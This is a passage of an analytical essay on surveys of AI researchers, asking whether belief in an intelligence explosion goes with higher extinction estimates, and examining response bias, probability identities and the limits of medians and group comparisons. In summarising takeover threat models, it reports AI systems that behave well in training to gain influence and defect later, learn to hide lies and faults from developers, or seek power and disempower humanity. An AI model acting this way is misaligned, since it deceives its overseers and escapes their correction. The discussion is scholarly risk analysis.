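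AI Impacts replies that most people couldn't have chosen in this way, because the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentions extinction. Recipients could have recognised Grace's name or followed the links to earlier surveys, but in 2022 she tried out invitations with different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic difference in the response rate. (She says herself that this was not a careful experiment.)

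Grace and colleagues also looked up 369 respondents and 589 people who had not responded. Mitchell was right that senior researchers answer less often, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But the opinions of those who did respond were much like everybody else's. Of all respondents, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 56% of those with more than 10,000. The exception was people who had spent at least twenty years in their field, of whom only 48% put the chance that high, so their median must be lower than 5%.

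People from industry were also underrepresented, but they gave the same median as academics on the extinction questions. Researchers who had studied in Asia were slightly underrepresented and gave a higher median, 10%, so correcting this imbalance would have raised the estimates slightly.

These comparisons can't detect a difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents of the same age, country and employer, and a moderate difference could change the median. If researchers who would give an extremely bad outcome at least 5% were about 40% more likely to respond than their colleagues, the true median would be below 5%. Response rates differed by as much as that between the groups that Grace and colleagues compared. But even if the worried researchers were twice as likely to respond, about 41% of the field would still give at least 5%, so the worry would be rare only if the bias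 were far larger.

Respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of such machines also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. This is the best evidence against an enormous bias, because concern about extinction is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey.

Answers can be high in a much more self-selected group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience of an event at Harvard an adapted version of the any-cause question, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

 

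*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists four possible reasons for the gap between that audience and the AI researchers: self-selection, changed wording, a choice of ranges instead of a free number, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. Self-selection may therefore explain much of the gap or only some of it.

### How many people answered

In the 2023 survey, 95% of all participants answered one of the three wordings of the extinction question, contrary to some critics' claim that only a handful did. AI Impacts also calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the people who dropped out or skipped the question were the least worried.

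The complaint applies more strongly to the 2022 survey. Only 149 people answered the any-cause wording that year, and 73% of those who began the survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023. The "extremely bad" question got 559 answers from 738 participants. On the extreme assumption that everyone else would have answered zero, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 48% to 36%. The 2022 figures are therefore considerably less reliable than those of 2023.

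### No mechanism

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encourages "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen, and that it leaves unclear what the AI could do and when. He fears that vague scenarios distract from more urgent problems. Dietterich objects that respondents don't analyze the risk carefully and don't have to justify their numbers. He also dislikes being told to assume HLMI, since not every researcher expects anyone to build it.

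Grace answers that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. In the FAQ she grants that the estimates are rough and probably unreliable. But she argues that even rough guesses are enough to refute the claim people used to make that nobody working in AI was worried. Governments also have to act on somebody's guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down.

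Dietterich's point about HLMI applies only to the "extremely bad" question. The three extinction wordings don't assume HLMI, and their mean answers were higher than that question's. His complaint about risk analysis is fair if somebody uses the 5% to measure the danger, but less fair if they use it to report what researchers think.

Van Erven's objection matters more for any comparison with belief in an intelligence explosion, because a respondent who fears an explosion and one who fears a gradual loss of control can both answer 10%. Even the control wording doesn't specify how fast humans lose control. But a question that names a mechanism excludes every other cause of the disaster, and it may change how likely the disaster seems, as the control wording perhaps did.

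### Percentages and one-in-X odds

When people have to answer in percent, they may write 5% for something they regard as extremely unlikely. Karger and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in an experiment with college-educated members of the public. One group read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. A reduction that large would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

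AI Impacts doubts that this error affected the ESPAI answers much. A respondent who thought the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, so the error is unlikely to explain an answer of 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it is unlikely that all of them were trying to write a tiny number. Grace knows of no other study that has found the effect, and AI researchers have more practice with numbers than the public does.

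These are good arguments against a rounding error, but weaker ones against the possibility that respondents have no definite probability in mind and take their cue from the question. A box for a percentage suggests numbers between 0 and 100, while the example of a lightning strike suggests odds in the hundreds of thousands, and there's no obvious reason to trust one cue more than the other. Karger and colleagues changed the examples and the answer format together, so their result doesn't show which change mattered. AI Impacts could find out by giving a random part of its next sample the "1 in X" format without the examples.

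## Reasons to expect the two beliefs to go together, and reasons not to

The same extinction estimate can depend entirely on an intelligence explosion or not at all.

A standard identity from probability theory makes the difference exact. Let E stand for an intelligence explosion and D for AI causing extinction or something comparably bad. P(E) is then a person's explosion credence and P(D) her extinction estimate. P(D|E) is the probability she gives to the catastrophe on the assumption that an explosion happens. The catastrophe must come either with an explosion or without one, so

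P(D) = P(D|E) × P(E) + P(D|not E) × P(not E).

Take again the researcher who gives an explosion 50% and a catastrophe 5%. Her two conditional probabilities must then add up to 10%, but they can do so in many ways:

- She thinks all the risk runs through an explosion. P(D|E) is 10%, P(D|not E) is zero, and ruling out an explosion takes her estimate from 5% to zero.
- She thinks an explosion makes no difference. Both probabilities are 5%, and ruling out an explosion leaves her estimate at 5%.
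- She thinks an explosion makes things worse but isn't the only danger. The probabilities might be 8% and 2%, and ruling out an explosion takes her to 2%.
- She thinks an explosion would protect people, perhaps because very capable machines could stop terrorists from misusing weaker ones. The probabilities might be 2% and 8%, and ruling out an explosion *raises* her estimate to 8%.

If she answers 50% and 5%, P(D|E) can't exceed 10% in any of these cases. Even if she attributes all of the danger to an explosion, she must give humanity a 90% chance of surviving one, so she can't consistently think that an explosion would probably kill everyone.

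ESPAI asks for P(D) and, roughly, for P(E), but not for either conditional probability. The gap between a thoughtful respondent's two conditional probabilities should depend on how much an explosion would add to the danger.

### How an explosion could raise the risk

The best-known argument that it would add a lot is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Grace's post *Superintelligence 6*, written for an online reading group she led on the book, summarizes the chapter on speed. Bostrom treats the growth of a system's intelligence as optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). At first, people supply most of the effort. After a point he calls *crossover*, the AI supplies most of it, and a smarter AI supplies more, so growth accelerates unless further improvements become difficult just as quickly.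 Bostrom concludes that machines will probably go from human level to superintelligence in between minutes and years, though he doesn't rule out decades.

Speed alone harms nobody. An AI that wanted exactly what people want would simply become more useful as it improved, so the argument also needs premises about goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, summarizes three of them:

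- Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (the *orthogonality thesis*).
- Human values are complicated, so an instruction like "make humans happy" leaves most of them out.
- Nearly every goal gives a machine a reason to acquire matter and energy, which people need too, so it can harm them without having any wish to (*instrumental convergence*).

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, contains the first and last of these, plus the premise that an early superintelligence could take control of any resources on earth.

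The premises about goals would apply just as well to machines that took a century to develop. An intelligence explosion matters because it would leave people fewer chances to correct a mistake.

One reason to expect the two beliefs to go together is that an intelligence explosion would leave people less time to respond to dangerous AI. Yudkowsky argues that if a machine can improve itself quickly by human standards, strategies that rely on people reacting to it or restraining it will probably fail in the long run. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a more modest point about *warning shots*, cases where people catch a fairly weak system seeking power, for example by lying or trying to escape. An early warning shot is easier to control and gives researchers time to learn from it. In an explosion, the first one might come only months before systems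 that nobody can correct. Laws and institutions would also have less time to adapt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that drives a century of technological progress in just a few years, and concludes that societies wouldn't have time for slow trial and error.

One developer could also get far ahead of the others. Suppose a company automates its research six months before its rivals do, and then progresses ten times faster. By the time they follow, it has made as much progress as used to take five years. Bostrom calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the comments under Grace's next post, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), agreed that very fast change could produce one, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to think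 of AI as exceptional. If the leading AI system has the wrong goals and a big lead, nobody else is strong enough to stop it.

Finally, a safety method that works well on AI systems weaker than its inventors might fail on much smarter ones. Carlsmith warns, for example, that a system penalized for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that developers would detect. With gradual progress, researchers could discover such failures one generation of AI at a time, but in an explosion, several generations could go by while they were still testing the first.

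### Objections to the argument

Much of the criticism concerns whether an explosion would happen at all. Grace found the chapter's case for a fast takeoff weak. She expects developers to exploit easy sources of improvement, such as spare hardware and the text on the internet, before AI reaches human level, so a human-level system would gain less from them. She also looked at renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980, and saw surprisingly little relationship between funding and technical progress. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks slower processes would soon limit the gains from faster thought.

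These are reasons to lower P(E), but they don't change P(D|E). Someone who accepts them can still believe that an explosion would be a disaster. Her extinction estimate should fall only to the extent that she thinks the risk depends on an explosion.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world, an objection that also bears on P(D|E). Yudkowsky describes a scenario along these lines, which he roughly attributes to Hanson and calls an "intelligence combustion". In this scenario, AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, with no single system contributing more than a tiny part of the progress. The economy ends up doubling every month to every year, and people have some chance to react.

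An economy that grows by 3% a year needs about 23 years to double, so even the slow end of that range is more than twenty times faster. A researcher who expects such growth could reasonably call ESPAI's explosion argument broadly correct, although Yudkowsky wouldn't call the result an intelligence explosion. She has no reason to expect one system to become far more powerful than the rest. Carlsmith also distinguishes between fast takeoffs, takeoffs that leave one actor far ahead, and takeoffs driven by a feedback loop, because each can happen without the others. Part of the case for a high P(D|E) therefore doesn't apply to everything that ESPAI respondents may have counted as an explosion.

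AI could speed up safety work too. Carlsmith expects people to use AI to detect and contain misbehaving systems, and if safety research accelerated as much as everything else, its methods needn't fall behind. But people would have to rely on research by AI systems whose trustworthiness is in doubt, and parliaments and courts wouldn't become ten times faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't always leave such problems to future AI. The possibility of faster safety work probably weakens the worry about safety methods more than the worry about time.

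### Catastrophe without an explosion

Christiano doubts that failure will come from a powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. His post *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two other ways people could lose control of AI.

In the slow one, which he calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. An automated police force reduces the number of reported crimes, eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies but lose any real influence over them. At first people can fix each bad measure as they notice it, but over time the fixing becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so they automate that too. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong.

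In the sudden scenario, called "going out with a bang", training produces some systems that seek influence, because behaving well in training is a good way to get it. They make themselves useful for as long as doing so gains them influence. Then a war or a serious cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail at once, and the influence-seeking ones no longer gain anything by cooperating. This catastrophe could happen quickly even if AI had taken decades to become that capable.

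In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI with human intentions makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If alignment were certain to fail as badly as possible, he would put the loss close to 100%. These figures measure lost value, not the probability of extinction, but they show how worried someone who doubts the traditional story can be.

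Carlsmith breaks the risk into six premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
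| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. (Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. With low-end and high-end values for the premises, the original figure had ranged from about 1% to about 40%.)

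None of the premises mentions an explosion, and Carlsmith says outright that serious risks can arise without one, but the estimate can still depend heavily on whether one happens. He is less sure of the fifth premise if takeoff is slow, because people could then still contain the damage. He gives no separate figures for worlds with and without an explosion, but a reader could keep his other numbers, give an explosion an even chance, and put the fifth premise at 60% with an explosion and 20% without. The fifth premise would still average 40% and the total risk of catastrophe would still be about 5%, but the risk would be 7.7% with an explosion and 2.6% without one.

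*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could plausibly lead to human extinction without a jump in capability or machines that plot together. In its account, economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they need people's work. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending, which people mostly finance by working, makes up about 70%. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human employees lose to companies that don't, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. In the milder outcome, people remain wealthy but no longer have much say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, they can't afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

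The obvious objection to all these scenarios is that people would notice the danger in advance. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expects people to notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic if progress is gradual, and presumably to stop building systems that fail in horrible ways.

Carlsmith answers that noticing a problem doesn't solve it. He adds that more capable systems will be better at hiding their faults, so warnings may become rarer while the danger grows, and that some developers will carry on regardless because they see less risk or want the profit. He compares this to climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and emissions are still a problem. Kulveit and colleagues add that the means of resistance may weaken together. Voters might want to protect human jobs, while the companies replacing those jobs use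 their growing wealth to influence both the voters and the government.

Warnings sometimes work. Carlsmith points out that accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have refrained from cloning humans. Gradual progress should therefore lower P(D|not E), but it's hard to see why it would reduce it to zero.

Another objection is that the gradual scenarios need AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A society in such upheaval might stop building better AI. This is a fair reason to lower P(D|not E), though AI that is already cheap and capable could do much of the damage without further progress.

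"Gradual" can also mean quite fast. Christiano writes that he is scared "even if we have several years", but ESPAI's explosion takes about that long. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a post about whether one actor could take over the world without an abrupt jump in AI, describes a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, which would take one to ten years if the original took a century. So part of what this literature calls slow would count as an explosion in the survey. Christiano also says that fast progress makes his problems worse, and Carlsmith agrees that it adds risk. Their arguments support probabilities like 8% with an explosion and 2% without one better than 5% in both cases.

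### An explosion that makes extreme outcomes likelier

An explosion could also increase the chances of a very good future. Yudkowsky insists that a sudden takeoff is not necessarily bad or inevitably good. He associates larger returns from self-improvement with "increased policy-dependent variance", meaning that the possible outcomes differ more and depend more on what people do beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies, but also opportunities to dramatically improve people's lives and collective decisions.

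Suppose a researcher expects this and gives an explosion a 50% chance. If it happens, she gives an extremely good outcome a 40% chance and an extremely bad one 8%. If it doesn't, she expects a more ordinary future and gives them 10% and 2%. Her overall answers are 25% for extremely good, 5% for extremely bad and 70% for everything between. She could consistently hope for an explosion even though she thinks it would quadruple the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

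### Shared reasons for both beliefs

Researchers' answers to the two questions can also be correlated because both depend on how capable they expect AI to become. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which each improvement is so much harder than the last that AI never replaces most skilled mental work and life goes on much as before. A researcher who expects this has little reason to fear either an explosion or gradual disempowerment, which requires machines that can outcompete people. One who expects AI to surpass people at everything may worry about both. The second researcher would then give higher answers to both questions than the first, even if neither thought that an explosion added to the danger.

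Temperament might have the opposite effect and make the two beliefs less likely to go together. An enthusiast for technology may expect rapid progress and a good outcome, while a pessimist may expect regulators and chip shortages to slow progress and the world to get worse anyway. If there are enough people like these, a comparison of respondents could hide a real effect of belief in an explosion on estimates of extinction.

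### What each view predicts

Imagine three groups of researchers, in which everybody shares the group's conditional probabilities and differs only in explosion credence. The first group thinks that all the risk runs through an explosion, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if one happens. The second gives a catastrophe 5% either way. The third expects an explosion to make both extremes likelier, with the probabilities from the example above. The identity then gives these answers:

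| Group | Answer | Explosion credence 10% | Explosion credence 50% | Explosion credence 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All risk through an explosion | Extremely bad | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| Explosion makes no difference | Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Explosion makes extremes likelier | Extremely bad | 2.6% | 5% | 7.4% |
| Explosion makes extremes likelier | Extremely good | 13% | 25% | 37% |
| Explosion makes extremes likelier | Everything between | 84.4% | 70% | 55.6% |

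In every group, people who give an intelligence explosion a 50% chance give an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, so only the answers of people with higher or lower credences can distinguish the views. Extinction estimates should rise with credence in an explosion if an explosion adds risk, and stay about the same if it makes no difference.

Higher extinction estimates among respondents who expect an explosion wouldn't show whether an explosion only adds danger or makes both extremes more likely. To tell these apart, one needs the question that covers five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad." If an explosion makes both extremes more likely, respondents who expect one should also give more probability to "extremely good" and less to the three middle outcomes. If it only adds danger, they shouldn't give more to "extremely good."

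Real respondents won't share their conditional probabilities, so their answers will scatter widely around any trend. The view that all risk runs through an explosion nevertheless sets a limit for each person, because a catastrophe that requires an explosion can't be likelier than the explosion. Someone who gives an explosion 10% and extinction 25% must see some other route to extinction, whatever her colleagues think. (This assumes that both answers are about the same future. If she assumed HLMI for only one of them, they could differ for that reason.)

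Comparing the two kinds of extinction question could also help to show whether researchers fear extinction because they expect an explosion, or hold both beliefs for shared reasons. Only the "extremely bad" question assumes HLMI, so doubts about whether AI will ever get that far should affect only the answers to the other wordings. If those doubts are the main reason the two beliefs go together, the link should be clearly weaker for the "extremely bad" question. If people fear the explosion itself, the link should be strong for both kinds of question, allowing for their different answer formats.

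## What the published totals can and cannot show

To find out whether researchers who expect an intelligence explosion give higher extinction estimates, one needs the *joint distribution* of the answers, which is how often respondents gave each combination of answers to the two questions. Articles about surveys mostly give *totals*, the distribution of answers to one question (statisticians call this a marginal distribution). Totals rule out some joint distributions, but the ESPAI totals rule out very few.

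### How many researchers hold both views

In 2023, 53% of respondents gave the explosion argument at least a 41% chance of being broadly correct, and 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The share who did both can't be larger than 38%. It reaches 38% if everyone who is worried also takes the argument seriously:

| Largest overlap | Extremely bad: 10% or more | Extremely bad: under 10% | All |
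|---|---|---|---|
| Argument: 41% or more | 38% | 15% | 53% |
| Argument: 40% or less | 0% | 47% | 47% |
| All | 38% | 62% | 100% |

The share can also be zero. Because 53% and 38% add up to only 91%, there is room for both groups without a single person belonging to both:

| No overlap | Extremely bad: 10% or more | Extremely bad: under 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument: 41% or more | 0% | 53% | 53% |
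| Argument: 40% or less | 38% | 9% | 47% |
| All | 38% | 62% | 100% |

The same totals could come from populations in which the two views overlap to very different degrees. With the largest possible overlap, 72% of the people who take the argument seriously are worried, and none of the others are. With no overlap, 81% of the people who don't take the argument seriously are worried, and none of those who do are. If the two answers were independent, about 20% of respondents would hold both views (0.53 × 0.38).

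A bigger survey wouldn't help much, because even at the top of their margins of error (59% and 40%), the two shares add up to only 99%.

Totals are more informative when both shares are large, because anything above 100% must be overlap. Grace and colleagues found that 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Added to the 53% who took the argument seriously, that makes 111%, so about 11% of respondents must have done both. Allowing for the margin of error on the 53%, the minimum overlap is between 5% and 17%. Concern at the 5% level is therefore not confined to people who reject the argument. This is a modest finding, since the overlap would be 31% if the answers were unrelated.

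A small poll from October 2026 has the same limitation. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. Of these, 49 thought that AI could already improve itself with little human involvement or would be able to within two years, and ten expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity. These totals don't show how many of the ten were among the 49, which could be anywhere from none to all.

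Separate totals for two questions don't show how each respondent answered both. thezvi found it seemingly contradictory that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, while more than half considered "substantial" or "extreme" concern appropriate for six AI scenarios. thezvi argues that someone who puts extinction at 10% should feel extreme concern. Some respondents may have been inconsistent, but it may also be that those who gave 10% chose "extreme" and those who chose "substantial" gave 1%.

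### Medians from different people

The median answers of 50% for P(E) and 5% for P(D) may come from two different people, so they don't show that the typical researcher gives P(D|E) at most 10%. By the identity for P(D), that limit does hold for a researcher who gives both answers.

The "extremely bad" question shows how badly medians can describe a person. The medians that AI Impacts reports for the five outcomes in 2023 are 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. They add up to 75% rather than the required 100%, so no respondent can have given that set of answers. (The means do add up to 100%.)

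Multiplying and dividing medians causes further trouble. Take five imaginary researchers who all think that AI can cause a catastrophe only through an explosion:

| Researcher | Explosion credence | Chance of catastrophe if there is an explosion | Extinction estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Ben | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Chloe | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| David | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Emma | 90% | 0% | 0% |
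| *Median* | *50%* | *40%* | *5%* |

The five researchers' median credence in an explosion is 50% and their median extinction estimate is 5%, similar to the survey's medians. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if an explosion happens is 40%. Dividing 5% by 50% to estimate that chance gives 10%, which is not the answer any of the five would give.

The same mistake can make worry look independent of an explosion. In the table, all of the worry depends on an explosion, even though the median researcher doesn't think one is more likely than not. Grace and colleagues write that "the median participant" did not overall expect an explosion across the three explosion questions, although no participant answered more than one of them. A reader who combines this with the 5% for an extremely bad outcome may picture one person who holds both views and infer, without support, that the worry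 must come from something other than an explosion.

Means are more useful here. A person's extinction estimate is at least as large as the part of it that involves an explosion, P(D|E) × P(E), and this inequality survives averaging:

mean of [P(D|E) × P(E)] ≤ mean of P(D).

The mean P(D) for the "extremely bad" question was 9% in 2023, and the mean rating of the explosion argument was an estimated 44%. Dividing 9% by 44% gives about 20%, the highest possible average of P(D|E) when people are weighted by their explosion credence, so that someone at 80% counts four times as much as someone at 20%. People who strongly expect an explosion therefore can't, on average, also expect it to end in an extremely bad outcome.

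However, the result depends on the generous assumptions that a rating of the argument equals the probability of an explosion and that both answers are about the same future. If the true mean for an explosion were 20%, the limit would rise to 45%. Using the mean of 16.6% from the three extinction wordings would also raise it. The limit applies to a weighted average of P(D|E), in which people who think an explosion is unlikely count for little, and not to the ordinary average. Among the five imaginary researchers, the weighted average is 16% and the ordinary one is 33%.

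### Comparing the waves

If worry about extinction depends on expecting an explosion, one might hope to see the two move together from one wave to the next. These are the figures available for all three waves with published explosion answers:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument: 41% or more | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| "Extremely bad", median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad", mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
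| Even chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, returning to its 2016 level, which AI Impacts gives on its page about the 2022 wave. The exception therefore looks like 2022 rather than 2023.

The published totals can support opposite conclusions about whether worry is linked to belief in an explosion. The explosion answers barely changed while the mean for "extremely bad" rose by more than half and fell again, which suggests that the two have little to do with each other. But both were highest in 2022, which suggests that they go together. The shared peak is very weak evidence, because with only three waves, two unrelated series have a one-in-three chance of peaking in the same year.

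The bigger problem is that the mean rating of the explosion argument changed by no more than about a point. Suppose all the risk comes from an explosion, and everybody thinks an explosion would have a 20% chance of ending extremely badly. A one-point rise in the mean probability given to an explosion should then raise the mean extinction estimate by 0.2 points. Nobody could detect that in these surveys, even though the risk would depend entirely on an explosion. A comparison over time can reveal a link only if belief in an explosion changes substantially.

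The rise to 14% also does not show that respondents in 2022 were worried about something other than an explosion, because they may have become more pessimistic about what an explosion would do. If P(D|E), the probability of extinction given an explosion, goes from 20% to 30% and the probability of an explosion stays the same, an extinction estimate that depends entirely on an explosion goes up by half.

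Averages can also hide changes in individuals. If half of all researchers raised both the probability they give to an intelligence explosion and their extinction estimate, and the other half lowered both by the same amount, neither average would change. The two beliefs would still have moved together in every researcher.

The expected date of HLMI isn't a good substitute for explosion credence, because it can change while that credence stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years closer while the mean for "extremely bad" fell. Over the earlier six-year period in which that mean rose, the date hardly moved. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave the date came closer again and extinction estimates rose slightly. This is only one instance of an earlier date accompanying higher estimates, and the explosion answers from that wave have not been published.

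Each wave also has different respondents. The four venues added in 2023 probably explain little of the fall in the mean, since researchers who published there answered much like the others. But AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions that year, and far fewer people gave up partway through the survey. Any of these changes could move a mean by a point or two, more than a realistic change in belief in an intelligence explosion would have.

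Following the same people over time would avoid some of these problems. AI Impacts tried this in 2022 with a "matched panel", but its page on that year's survey doesn't include the panel's results.

### Four groups of experts

Groups of researchers differ from each other more than the waves do. The best example is the survey that Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013, because they put questions about both superintelligence and catastrophe to four very different groups:

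- **PT-AI** was made up of participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki. Most did no technical work, and many were critical of big claims about progress.
- **AGI** was made up of participants in two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building artificial general intelligence and one on its impacts and risks.
- **EETN** is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
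- **TOP100** was a list of the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

The survey used a less demanding definition of HLMI than ESPAI does: a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". It asked respondents how likely a machine was to greatly surpass *every* human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty years. Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run impacts of HLMI, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

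| | PT-AI | AGI | EETN | TOP100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 88 | 111 | about 250 | 100 | 549 |
| Answers | 43 | 72 | 26 | 29 | 170 |
| Response rate | 49% | 65% | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Even chance of HLMI by (median) | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
| **Superintelligence after HLMI (median)** | | | | | |
| Within 2 years | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Within 30 years | 60% | 90% | 55% | 50% | 75% |

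The mean probabilities for the long-run impact of HLMI were:

| | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The AGI group gave the highest probabilities both to superintelligence within two years and to an extremely bad outcome, and PT-AI gave the second highest. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors gave low probabilities to both. Across the four groups, the correlation between the two-year medians and the means for "extremely bad" is 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

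It would be natural to conclude that people who expect a fast jump to superintelligence are more worried. But these are figures for groups, and the conclusion is about people. Inferring a relationship between individuals from a relationship between groups is called the *ecological fallacy*, and the relationship can even be the other way round. Here is an invented breakdown that fits the published figures for two of the groups:

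| | Superintelligence within 2 years | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, 36 people | 5% | 40% |
| AGI, the other 36 | 25% | 8% |
| *AGI, published figures* | *15%* | *24%* |
| EETN, 13 people | 0% | 10% |
| EETN, the other 13 | 10% | 2% |
| *EETN, published figures* | *5%* | *6%* |

In this example, the people in each group who expect a fast jump are much less worried than their colleagues, but the AGI group still has the higher figure in both columns.

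I don't think the real answers looked like this, but the groups differed in so many ways that the pattern across them could arise even if the two beliefs were unrelated. People who travel to Oxford for conferences on general AI and its risks have probably heard the arguments for a fast takeoff and for a catastrophe, often from the same speakers. They may hold both beliefs because of the people they spend time with. Response rates ranged from 10% to 65% and were highest in groups whose members had attended conferences organized or hosted by the people running the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire".

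Müller and Bostrom see a notable difference in the answers about impact between the "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and the "technical" ones (EETN and TOP100). The label "theoretical" fits the AGI group poorly, since they also write that the vast majority of its members do technical work. The groups also overlapped somewhat. Anyone who belonged to two of them received one questionnaire, and their answers counted toward both.

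Differences between regions in ESPAI also don't show that, within either region, the people who expect HLMI sooner are more worried about extinction. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia also gave a higher median on the extinction questions.

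Comparisons between company insiders and the rest of the field have the same weakness. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. In *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article about the series on smartmania.cz, Geoffrey Irving compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, while the median in the 2024 ESPAI was 10%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and a disproportionate number came from safety teams. Many may have been worried before they saw AI speeding up AI research, so the difference does not show that seeing it makes insiders worry more.

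### Was the worry about superintelligence?

Müller and Bostrom connect the two subjects more closely in their summary than in their questions. They report that experts expect superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, and that the chance is about one in three that "this development" will be bad or extremely bad for humanity. They also present the answers about impact under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". But the impact question asked respondents to assume HLMI and judge *its* overall impact, without mentioning superintelligence.

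The difference could be large. On average, respondents gave a 62% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI and a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. If all the bad outcomes occurred in futures with superintelligence in that period, the chance of a bad outcome in those futures would be 31% divided by 62%, or 50%. (This is again an average that gives more weight to people who consider superintelligence likely.) If superintelligence made no difference for anyone, the figure would be about 31%. It could even be zero, because futures without superintelligence have an average probability of 38%, which is more than the 31% for bad outcomes. So the averages alone can't establish whether respondents think superintelligence makes bad outcomes more likely, less likely or neither.

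Müller and Bostrom could reply that respondents must have had superintelligence in mind when they answered the question about impact. The question about superintelligence came immediately before it on the same web page, and "in the long run" leaves plenty of time for superintelligence to arrive. That seems plausible for the AGI group, whose median was 90% within thirty years, but less so for the most cited authors, whose median was 50%. Every respondent received both questions, and Müller and Bostrom put the raw answers online, so anyone can check whether the people who expected superintelligence were the ones who expected a bad outcome.

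## Comparing the two answers of the same respondent

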